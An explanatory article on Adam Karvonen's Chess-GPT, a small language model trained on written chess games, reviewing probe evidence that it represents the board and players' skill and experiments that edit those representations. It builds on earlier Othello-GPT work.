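# Chess-GPT: Adam Karvonen's test of whether a language model trained on chess games represents the board

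## Othello-GPT and the question it left open, 2022 to 2023

Chess-GPT is a small language model that learned chess only from written games. It trained on PGN strings, which record games as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and its only task was to predict the next character. Adam Karvonen built it to address a question left open by Othello-GPT, an earlier model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers had found the state of the board encoded in Othello-GPT's internal numbers, but the clean result came from a version trained on millions of random games. Karvonen wanted to know whether a model trained on games between real people also forms an internal board. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (January 2024), he found that Chess-GPT does, and that it also encodes an estimate of the players' skill.

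### Reading a network's activations

A language model takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit into which the designers split the text, usually a word or part of a word, but a single character in Chess-GPT and a single move in Othello-GPT. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token without being given the meanings of the tokens, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

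The model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns its input into a prediction. In a GPT, these accumulate in the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token (512 numbers in both Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT). Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. It first adds the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

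A linear probe is a classifier that applies one matrix to these activations to predict some property, such as what stands on a given square. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of 512, and that after some move they were (2, −1). A probe that sorts one square into "empty", "mine" and "yours" could then look like this:

| | empty | mine | yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight on the first number | 0 | 1 | −1 |
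| weight on the second number | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the vector by the matrix gives the scores −1, 2 and −2. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts "mine" with a probability of about 94%. The real probes use a separate 512-row matrix for each of the 64 squares. Researchers fit the matrices on positions whose boards they know, without changing the model's weights. They then measure square accuracy (the share of squares the probe gets right) on positions not used for fitting.

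A non-linear probe puts a small hidden layer between the activations and the scores. It can find more than a linear probe, but its success is harder to interpret because a strong enough probe could work out the board itself from a plain record of the moves. One check is the untrained baseline, the accuracy of the same probe on a model with random weights. A model with random weights still preserves some information about the moves, so only the gap in accuracy between the trained and untrained models reflects what the model learned.

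Probes also don't show whether the model uses the information they find. To test that, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes as predicted.

### Surface statistics or a world model

This work addresses a disagreement about what a model can learn from next-token prediction. Some researchers hold that a model trained on text picks up only surface statistics, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a long list of correlations with no causal model behind them. Others hold that the model builds a world model, an internal representation of the state behind the text, and uses it to predict what follows. The difference matters in practice because correlations can fail on input unlike the training data.

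Kenneth Li, who led the Othello-GPT study, turned the argument into a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow sits outside a window where two friends play Othello and call out their moves. It can't see the board, but after a while it starts calling out moves that are almost always legal. Legal moves alone are weak evidence that the crow represents the board. Then one friend finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The other secretly rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to a successful probe, and moving them corresponds to an intervention.

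A more exact definition came from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Let W be the world (an Othello game in progress), α the process that turns it into text (writing down the moves), and f₁ the part of the network that turns text into activations. A world model is a simplified picture M of the world, together with a simple function g, such as a linear probe, that recovers M from the activations. In symbols, g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W), where φ is the direct route from world to picture: looking at the board. Three further conditions keep the definition from being trivial:

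- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers M straight from the input text.
- It is *emergent* if no such function recovers M from the output either.
- It is *causal* if M determines some aspect of what the network puts out.

Good play is not enough under this definition. A lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing a model of the game.

### Othello-GPT

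Othello suits the test because the move list records only where each new disc goes, not which other discs change colour. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour, so one move can change squares far away.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to (discs occupy the four centre squares at the start). They generated one training set of 20 million games by picking random legal moves. For the other, they combined 7,605 and 132,921 human games from two online sources and used 80% of the total, about 112,000 games, for training. Karvonen's figure of roughly 130,000 human games matches the larger source alone.

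They then ran the same tests on both trained models and on a model with random weights. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and the table gives the error in the best layer.

| | Random weights | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top prediction | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Linear probe, squares wrong | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear probe, squares wrong | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

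Memorised games cannot explain the 0.01% error rate, because the model did almost as well when Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. It still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on the ordinary test games. The linear probes did little better on trained models than on models with random weights, but the non-linear probes did far better, so the team concluded that the model represented the board internally in some essentially non-linear form.

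Next they edited that board. They chose one disc to flip in a position and used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board. They did this at the fourth layer and every later one, because the later layers would otherwise still use unaltered information. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the model's N most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more telling because no training game ever led to such a board.

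Li and colleagues ran all these interventions on the random-game model. For the human-game model they report the legality test, the two kinds of probe and a set of "latent saliency maps", but no intervention score. The maps show how far the probability of the predicted move drops when an edit flips each disc in turn. In the random-game model, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the human-game model many other discs mattered too, which the team attributed to strategy.

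Karvonen calls the human-game results poor. That is fair compared with the random-game model, because an error of 9.4% means about six wrong squares per board, while the random-game model has about one. It is a bit harsh in absolute terms, because training on human games still cut the non-linear probe's error by more than half.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had reached only 75.0% accuracy on the random-game model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) solved this puzzle in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by relabeling the squares as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player to move. With the new labels, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6%.

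A disc that stays black for several turns shows why. When Black is to move, the disc is "mine", and the first number in the two-number example above might be +2. On White's turn, the same disc is "yours", and the number would be −2. The number changes sign every turn, but a black/white probe has fixed weights. If the probe treats a positive number as black, it classifies the disc correctly on Black's turns and incorrectly on White's. Reversing the weights would make it correct on White's turns but incorrect on Black's.

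Telling a linear probe whose turn it is does not help it find a disc's color. Let m be +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m and s have the same sign. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, am + bs + c, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to give c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to give c < 0, so no weights satisfy all four. A hidden layer can compare the two signs, and Karvonen relays Nanda's guess that the non-linear probe had learned to do this.

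The stall at 75% fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

How impressive 99.6% is depends on the baseline. Nanda and colleagues give an untrained baseline of 34 to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty" and hard to reconcile with the 71 to 73% implied by the earlier team's error rates. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses a stronger baseline, a classifier that is given who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never computes a flip. In the black/white encoding, it gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations gets 74%, so the old linear result required no knowledge of flips. In the mine/yours encoding, the same kind of classifier gets 81% and the linear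 probe 99%, and most of that gap must come from flips that the model has computed.

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Each class in a linear probe corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, given by the column of weights for that class. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at each layer: x′ = x + αp, where x is the residual stream, p the direction and α a scaling factor. In 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without intervention to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from gradient descent. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. It is reassuring that addition works equally well, because gradient descent can push activations into states the network never produces by itself.

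In the same paper, Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe had all 64 squares right, which did not fit their other results. Interventions still worked in those positions (0.11 errors against 1.99), but they suspected that the model also had shortcuts for the endgame that do not use the full board. Later work such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) assumes that the model first updates the board and then predicts legal moves from it, though other researchers have since questioned how much of its play depends on that board.

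### Random games and human games

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* calls these two studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence for emergent world models in language models. But the near-perfect probes and the measured interventions all came from models trained on random games. Nanda and colleagues did not use the human-game model, so neither paper reports a mine/yours probe on it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) asks whether language models form robust world models only when they train on large synthetic datasets.

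Karvonen had two reasons to care about the difference between random games and games played by people. First, almost no real text resembles random Othello. A program can generate a random game by listing the legal moves at each turn and picking one at random, but there is no similar list to sample from for computer code, let alone prose. Second, random games make the rules unusually easy to learn, because the best possible prediction is simply the set of legal moves, which depends only on the position. People play the moves they like, and a model can predict many of those from habit and fashion.

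The second reason was a surprising report in September 2023 that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at around 1800 Elo (Slatton, 2023). Elo is a rating of playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a level Slatton put at 1700 and lost to it at 2000, and it never attempted an illegal move. Carlini, a casual player, connected the same model to the chess site Lichess and lost to it. The model had learned to play well from internet text, not random games, but OpenAI had not published its weights, so outsiders could not probe it for a representation of the board.

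Karvonen's guess was that the human-game Othello model had simply seen too few games, something like 130,000 against 20 million. The rival explanation is that human games are worse teachers, however many there are. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later produced numbers that bear on this when they retrained several models on both kinds of game at different dataset sizes. For a GPT-2 that started from random weights, the rates of illegal predictions were:

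| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| about 120,000 (all human games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| all random games | – | under 0.1% |

Random games have no advantage when the datasets are the same size, and the model trained on 2 million of them still did worse than the one trained on all the human games. This favours Karvonen's guess but is not conclusive, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games of its own kind, and human games may be easier to continue legally since they follow familiar sequences of moves. The table also measures whether the models predict legal moves, not how accurately they represent the board internally.

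No one could enlarge the set of human Othello games a hundredfold, but billions of chess games were already available online. Karvonen downloaded 16 million of them from Lichess, 120 times the number in the human Othello set he was comparing against.

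## January 2024: training Chess-GPT and reading the board and the players' skill from it

### The models and their chess

Karvonen first considered fine-tuning an open model, Llama 7B or OpenLlama 3B, but dropped the idea almost at once to save money on renting graphics cards. Instead, he trained small models from scratch using nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's public code for training GPTs. There are two main versions of Chess-GPT, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both take in at most 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns (a turn is one move by each player).

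Their vocabulary is just the 32 characters needed to write PGN strings. A standard tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, and storing a vector of 512 numbers for each would have added about 25 million parameters, as many as the whole 8-layer model has. The drawback is that Chess-GPT has to write its moves one character at a time. To play Nf3, it must output "N", "f" and "3", and a single wrong character can make the move illegal.

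The 16 million Lichess games come to about 6.5 billion characters, and training went through them roughly nine times. Karvonen reports in the paper that this took 72 hours on one RTX 3090 (a consumer graphics card) for the 8-layer model and 38 hours on four of them for the 16-layer model. The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. If illegal moves occur independently, the 16-layer model would get through 40 moves without one in about 92% of games, and the 8-layer model in about 85%.

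Karvonen made a second training set of 5 million games in which Stockfish, at a strength he put at 3200 Elo, played White against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200. He hoped superhuman play would be better training data than human play. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, he estimated that a model trained only on Stockfish games played 100 to 200 Elo better, but noted that the test favoured it because the opponent was also Stockfish.

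Against Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, the 8-layer model trained on human games scored 46% and the 16-layer one scored 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen puts that level at about 1300 Elo, so by the usual Elo formula 64% corresponds to about 1400. The 1300 figure is approximate because Stockfish's developers rated the level at 1320 with 120 seconds per move, and he allowed it 0.1 seconds. To measure the effect of the shorter time limit, he ran 1,000 games between the 0.1-second version and one given 10 seconds per move. The 0.1-second version still scored 45%.

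The post originally overstated how well Chess-GPT did against stronger opponents. The model reaches its input limit after about 180 moves, counting both players' moves, and the analysis code recorded every game unfinished at that point as a draw. Karvonen noticed an unusual number of draws against Stockfish levels 5 to 9. He then had Stockfish evaluate the unfinished positions and awarded the game to any player ahead by more than 100 centipawns (one pawn). Under this rule, Stockfish won 77% of the unfinished games. The correction did not change his Elo estimate.

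Karvonen checked whether the model was repeating games from its training data. In a random sample of 100 of its games, none matched any training game by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying whole games. It could still have been using heuristics that happen to work in many similar positions, and he had to look at its activations to rule that out.

### The board probe

Karvonen's probe works like the linear ones for Othello-GPT, with one matrix per square and a softmax, but it has 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Each matrix is 512 by 13, so the 64 squares need about 426,000 weights per layer. He fitted the matrices on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the models had trained on.

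Each move in a PGN string takes several characters, and the state of the board is ambiguous halfway through a move like "Nf3", so he also had to choose where to read the activations. He trained one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. For White's turns, he read the activations at each full stop, as in "1.e4 e5 2.", where White's move comes next. For Black's, he read them at every other space, just after White's move.

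The square accuracies in the best layer were:

| Model | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.2% | – |
| 16 layers, human games | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 8 layers, human games | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 70.8% | 75.0% |

The post's headline accuracy of 99.2% came from the Stockfish-trained model, which is the wrong model to quote in a project about whether human games produce an internal board. The best human-game result at the time was 98.6%, with nearly twice as many errors. The paper's 99.6% does come from human games, so the claim about human games still holds.

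The reason the human-game figures improved is less clear. Karvonen says only that he reran some experiments with larger samples. The untrained baselines also rose by about four points, which suggests that at least part of the change came from the probes or the test positions rather than better models.

A linear probe is too simple to work out the position by itself, because the board is not a linear function of the characters in a PGN string. For example, "Nf3" gives the square where a knight lands but not the one it left, and "O-O" moves two pieces without naming a square. If a linear probe can find the pieces from the model's activations, the model must have already computed most of the position. Probes are about 25 points more accurate on trained models than on untrained ones, which supports this.

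Accuracy peaks around layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger (the paper also gives these as 5 and 11, apparently because the code counts layers from zero). Karvonen had expected that it would be most efficient to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Instead, the deeper model takes twice as many layers to reach comparable accuracy, and both models get there about three quarters of the way through. He attributes this to the model computing many things in parallel. Training may also give the model no reason to finish the board early, as long as it is ready for the later layers that use it.

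### White and black, or mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues had found that Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", which is why linear probes for colour failed on it. Karvonen concluded that Chess-GPT encodes pieces the same way. He guessed that the model learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

Karvonen's separate probes for White and Black would be just as accurate if the model stored plain colours, so their high accuracy is no evidence that it represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". His published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, in fact labels pieces by colour, with a white pawn as 1 and a black pawn as −1, whoever is to move. But White's probes are given only positions with White to move, where "white" and "mine" mean the same thing.

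Better evidence comes from a single probe that he trained on both players' turns with white/black labels. It reached only 86% accuracy, which is still well above the untrained baseline, partly because a piece on the first two ranks is usually white. If the model stored each colour in one fixed direction, one probe could work on both turns with little loss of accuracy, so something about the encoding must change from turn to turn. The change need not reflect ownership, because White's and Black's turns also differ in the character at which the probe reads the activations (a full stop or a space), and this alone could shift them.

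A more direct test would be to run White's probes on Black's turns and see whether they label Black's pieces as white. Neither the post nor the paper includes this test. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) provide some support in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They found a feature in the 8-layer model that is active for a knight on e7 when White is to move and on e2 when Black is. They interpret it as the opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, so the model may even represent the board from the perspective of the player to move.

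Other chess models need not use the mine/yours encoding. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained their own 12-layer models, some of them on Karvonen's datasets, and probed the last layer with colour labels on both players' turns. They call their accuracies comparable to his, which is true of their best probes, at almost 100%. But those probes were trained together with the model and so helped to shape its activations. When they fitted probes to finished next-token models, as he did, accuracy ranged from 84% to 97%, with the highest figure for the Lichess games. That 97% is far above 86%, though it still means about two wrong squares per board, against about a quarter of a square for Karvonen's best probe. A model trained on much the same human games can evidently store colour in a form that one linear probe can read on every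 turn. Their models also read moves in a different notation, in which "e2e4" gives both the starting and the destination square, and this may explain some of the difference.

### How good is 99.6%?

A chessboard has 64 squares, and an error on just one can change which moves are legal. A commenter on Karvonen's LessWrong post pointed out that 99.2% accuracy per square is consistent with getting only half of all positions completely right, and asked whether Karvonen had checked this. The post and paper don't give whole-board accuracy, but the per-square accuracy limits what it could be.

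At 99.2%, the average board has 64 × 0.008 = 0.51 wrong squares. The worst case for whole-board accuracy is that the errors spread out as thinly as possible, with never more than one on a board. Then 51% of boards contain an error and 49% are perfect. If each square goes wrong independently of the others, the share of perfect boards is 0.992⁶⁴, or 60%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

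| Square accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards, at least | Perfect boards, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.6% (human games, post) | 0.90 | 10% | 41% |
| 99.2% (Stockfish games, post) | 0.51 | 49% | 60% |
| 99.6% (human games, paper) | 0.26 | 74% | 77% |

The commenter was right about the headline figure, and the post's result on human games was even weaker. The paper's figure implies that the probe gets every square right on about three quarters of boards or more. The true share is probably higher than an estimate that assumes independent errors, because errors in chess tend to come in pairs. If the probe misses a rook's move from a1 to d1, it gets both squares wrong, and when errors fall on the same board, more boards have none.

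The 16-layer model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, which is well above all of these estimates. The results are compatible because a misplaced pawn on one side of the board often doesn't affect whether a move on the other side is legal. A linear probe may also miss information that the model has in some other form.

Another worry is that easy squares inflate the score. Every game starts with 32 empty squares and 32 pieces on their home squares, and many of those pieces stay there for a long time. In the opening, a probe could get most of the board right just from how far along the string it is, without following the moves. This helps explain how models with random weights reach 75%.

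Karvonen and colleagues checked this on the 8-layer model by leaving out empty squares and every piece still on its starting square. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of pieces it reports that are really there with the share of real pieces it finds (1 is perfect). Without the easy squares, F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. They also report an F1 of 0.26 for a linear probe on a model with random weights. Most of the untrained model's apparent knowledge of the board therefore came from squares where nothing had happened, unlike the trained model's. I think this is the strongest evidence in this work for the board probe.

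In Karvonen's breakdown by piece, the trained 16-layer model's lowest F1 for any class is 0.983, for the opponent's king. With random weights, the scores for pieces range from 0.47 to 0.67.

The test positions leave out most endgames. The data-preparation notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* discards games shorter than 365 characters, about half of them, and cuts the rest to that length, roughly the first 35 turns. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes got steadily worse at locating pieces late in the game, while the growing number of empty squares kept overall accuracy high. Chess-GPT's probes may have the same weakness.

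### Estimating the players' skill

Unlike random Othello games, human chess games have players of different skill levels. A beginner and an expert choose different moves in the same position, so a model that could tell them apart would predict the next character better. Karvonen expected Chess-GPT to have learned to do this, and he used White's rating as the label for a second linear probe. The Lichess data include the players' ratings, but the PGN strings that the model reads do not.

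Karvonen first had the probe predict the player's Elo rating, using activations from turns 25 to 35 because a few opening moves reveal little about skill. Its average error was 150 Elo, only modestly better than the 215 he got with the same probe on a model with random weights. Even a poor method won't have a very large average error here, because most of the players have ratings within a band of less than 400 points.

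He then made the task easier by asking only whether White was a weak or a strong player. In the paper, Karvonen sets the limits at below 1550 and above 2050. The results were:

| Model | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, human games | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, human games | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 65.8% | 70.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so even the untrained models preserve some clues to skill from the text. Training adds about 20 points.

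These numbers come from only a third of the games, because the code sorts the games into six equal groups by White's rating and uses only the lowest and highest groups. When two players are 500 points apart, the Elo formula gives the stronger one an expected score of about 95%. Telling such players apart is much easier than telling a 1700-rated player from a 1900-rated one, and the regression result suggests that the probe is not very good at the harder task.

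The grouping probably also explains why the limits differ between versions, since limits set by dividing a sample into sixths move when the sample changes. The LessWrong version of the post has 1550 and 2050, like the paper, while the current version on Karvonen's site has 1516 and 2029. The accuracies are the same in both versions of the post, 89% against 66%, so the difference in limits matters little.

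Showing that the probe detects skill is harder. Karvonen concedes that the model may have learned some feature that mostly correlates with skill. Stronger players choose different openings, for example, and leave fewer pieces undefended, and a probe could be highly accurate by detecting either difference. A rating also reflects a player's results over many games, but the model is given only one, so at best it can estimate how strong the play in that game looks.

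Skill is easiest to read at the final layer, unlike the board. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of skill, which then influences the choice of move in the last layers. But skill probes on models with random weights also improve with depth, which he calls peculiar and could not explain. The pattern across layers is therefore weak support for his hypothesis.

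Karvonen acknowledged in the post that interventions on the internal board and the skill estimate would strengthen the evidence. He explained that he had run out of time because this was a Christmas break project. In the LessWrong version, he wrote that he was already working on those experiments and hoped to publish them within a couple of weeks.

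## March 2024: editing the board and the skill estimate inside the model

Karvonen published the promised experiments in March 2024 in a post called *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, which he later turned into the paper. He deleted pieces from the model's internal board and checked whether it moved as if they were gone. He also shifted its estimate of the players' skill and measured how well it played.

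### Deleting a piece

Karvonen makes both edits by adding a direction p, scaled by α, to the residual stream x, giving x′ = x + αp. Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT have the same form. To delete a piece, Karvonen subtracts the board probe's column of weights for that piece on its square, such as "my pawn on c2", which lowers the probe's score for the pawn.

Karvonen illustrates the test with a position in which White is to move and has a pawn on c2:

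1. He gives the model the PGN string and takes the most probable character at each step. The resulting move is c3, which moves the pawn from c2.
2. He removes the pawn from a copy of the board in a chess program and subtracts the "my pawn on c2" vector from the model's residual stream. He leaves the PGN string as it was, so the text still implies a pawn on c2.
3. He samples five new moves from the edited model, drawing each character at random according to the model's probabilities.
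4. The chess program checks whether each move is legal on the original board and on the board without the pawn.

Karvonen deletes the piece the model was about to move. Deleting a random piece would test very little, because most legal moves would stay legal and the model would probably not have moved that piece anyway.

Over 5,000 cases, the shares of legal moves were:

| | Original board | Altered board |
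|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models score about 41% on the altered board because random sampling often picks a move by some other piece.

The script in *chess_llm_interpretability* takes its cases from the first 30 White turns of up to 200 games, so many are similar positions from the same game. This makes the figures less precise than if the cases came from 5,000 separate games, but it can't explain a difference of 50 points. The script tests only White's moves and skips king moves, since a legal position needs a king.

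### Did the edit remove the pawn or only suppress the move?

The increase in legal moves on the altered board, from 40.5% to 92.0%, doesn't show whether the edit changed the model's internal board or only made the model less likely to move the c2 pawn. If the edit only discouraged moving that pawn, the model would move another piece instead. Most such moves are legal with or without the pawn, so the share of legal moves would still rise sharply.

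The more informative result is that the share of moves legal on the original board fell from almost 100% to 85.4%. If the model had only stopped moving the removed pawn, that share would have stayed almost the same. The drop suggests that the model also played moves that removing the pawn had made legal, such as moving a queen from d3 to c2.

At least 6.6% (92.0 − 85.4) of the edited larger model's moves were legal only with the piece gone. The share is higher if any of its moves were legal on the original board but not on the altered one. For the 8-layer model, the minimum is 8.6%. Without the edit, the share was at most 0.1% for the larger model and 0.2% for the smaller, because nearly all their moves were legal on the original board.

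Damage to the model from the edit is unlikely, on its own, to explain why so many moves fit the altered board. Of the edited 16-layer model's moves, 14.6% were illegal on the original board, and almost half of these (6.6% of all its moves) were legal on the altered one. A damaged model might make illegal moves of all kinds, but deleting one particular piece would make few of them legal.

Some of the 6.6% may come from chess notation. If two knights can reach f3, PGN requires the move to specify which one, as in "Ngf3", and the script counts a plain "Nf3" as illegal. After one of the knights is deleted, "Nf3" is correct. An edit that only suppressed the "g" could produce the same result, so these moves are weaker evidence. Karvonen doesn't report how many there were, but deleting a pawn cannot cause this problem.

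This is good evidence that the later layers use the board representation that the probe reads. But it is direct evidence for only a small share of the moves, because suppression could explain most of the improvement in legality. It is also hard to say how large that share should be, since it depends on how often the missing piece opens up a move worth playing.

The experiment only removes pieces. Adding one would be a harder test, because suppression can't make a model move a piece that the game never put on that square. The Othello-GPT edits were more demanding in this respect, because Li and colleagues also counted it as an error when the model missed a newly legal move.

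### Where to edit, and how strongly

Karvonen got the results above by editing several layers at once: the last four in the 8-layer model, and every second layer from the sixth to the fourteenth in the 16-layer one. Editing just one layer of the smaller model gave these rates of legal moves on the altered board:

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
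| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing only the best layer gives a result within five points of the full edit. That layer is next to layer 6, where the board probe is most accurate. Editing the last layer barely improves on the unedited model's 41.0%, presumably because by then the model has used the board to choose its move. Editing either of the first two layers gives a result far below 41.0%, so the edit must do damage there. If later layers had just restored the missing piece from the text, the model would have played about as it did without the edit.

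Even the full edit has side effects. Karvonen drew heat maps of the probe's scores for white pawns before and after deleting the one on c2. That pawn disappeared from the map, but the others became less distinct. Subtracting αp changes the score for another piece, with direction q, by −α(p·q), which is zero only if p and q are perpendicular. Some interference is unavoidable because there are more than 700 possible combinations of piece and square, and a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions.

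A commenter on Karvonen's LessWrong post offered another explanation. Hazineh and colleagues had found in 2023 that Othello-GPT also represents configurations such as three discs in a row. If Chess-GPT similarly represents configurations of pawns, removing one pawn would disturb the representation of its neighbours. Both explanations could be true, and Karvonen did not test either.

If the strength of the edit, α, is too small, the model still moves the missing piece, and if α is too large, the model outputs random characters. Karvonen tried a range of strengths on each move to estimate how much a better choice could help. With the best strength for each move, about 98% of moves were legal.

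The 98% figure is an upper bound, because Karvonen's code picks the best edit strength after seeing which moves were legal. Each result also depends on five random samples, so taking the best of several attempts would raise the score even if strength made no difference. Nobody could get this success rate in practice, but it suggests that many failures come from edits that are too weak or too strong.

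He also tried to calculate the strength in advance. If A is the activation vector, P the probe's column for the piece and V the vector to subtract, then subtracting sV changes the probe's score from A·P to A·P − s(V·P). Setting the new score to a target t gives s = (A·P − t)/(V·P). For example, with a score of 5, a target of −10 and V·P = 3, s would be 5. Even with the best target, about −10, this method did 1 to 2 points worse than using the same strength everywhere. Neither gradient descent on the activations nor adding the "empty square" vector beat plain subtraction, although adding that vector had worked almost perfectly in Othello-GPT.

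A fixed strength may fall short partly because the best strength changes during the game. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) deleted pieces from the board in their own 12-layer chess model. They measured strength relative to the size of the activations and found that the best value at move x was roughly 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ. This value falls quickly over the first few moves and then levels off, while the range of strengths that work narrows.

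### The skill vector

For the second edit, Karvonen needed what he called a skill vector, a direction that leads from weak play to strong play. He built it in two ways. One was to take the skill probe, which has one column of weights for weak players and one for strong players, and subtract the weak column from the strong one. The other, called contrastive activations, was to average the model's activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players, do the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtract the weak average from the strong one. If the averages were (3, 1) for strong players and (1, 2) for weak ones, the skill vector would be (2, −1).

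Adding the vector should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. Karvonen derived the vector only from turns 25 to 35 but applied it at every character of the game. He kept the edit small enough that at least 98% of moves stayed legal.

He then had the models play Stockfish at its lowest level, starting either from the normal position or after 20 random moves. Each win rate comes from 5,000 games, with draws again counting as half a win:

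| Model and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Without edits, the win rates from the normal position are a few points higher than the 64% and 46% in the earlier test, probably because Karvonen now limited Stockfish to searching 100,000 positions per move, which took much less time.

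These results used contrastive activations, which Karvonen says worked better than the probe's weights in every skill test. His figures support this only for improving play. After random moves, adding the probe's vector raised the two models' win rates to 42.2% and 24.7%, which are lower than those in the table. But from the normal position, subtracting the probe's vector reduced the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, a larger drop for both models than the contrastive vector caused.

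From the normal starting position, adding the vector helps only a little. By the Elo formula, the 16-layer model gains about 20 points when Karvonen adds the vector and loses about 490 when he subtracts it. He suggests that there was little room to improve because the average training game was at 1,690 Elo, above the model's strength. The model was already imitating players better than itself without the vector.

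The losses are weak evidence that the vector represents skill, because many other disturbances would make a model play badly. The 98% legality rule excludes a complete breakdown but not a general decline in move quality. Karvonen reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size, which would have tested whether any disturbance that large weakens play. The improvements are stronger evidence, because a disturbance rarely makes play better. The largest improvements came after random openings.

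### Weak play after random openings

Starting games with 20 random moves cut the 16-layer model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen attributed the drop to Chess-GPT's task, which is to predict how a game continues, whether or not the moves are good. Players who open with 20 random moves are probably weak, so an accurate prediction is that they will keep playing badly. A sceptic could instead take the drop as proof that the model had learned superficial patterns from human games and could not play well outside them.

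In the post, he compares this with GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions such as "How do you sporgle a morgle?" with more nonsense. Silly questions in ordinary text are often followed by silly answers, so these replies did not necessarily show the lack of understanding that critics saw in them. GPT-3 could also identify the nonsense when the prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to such questions.

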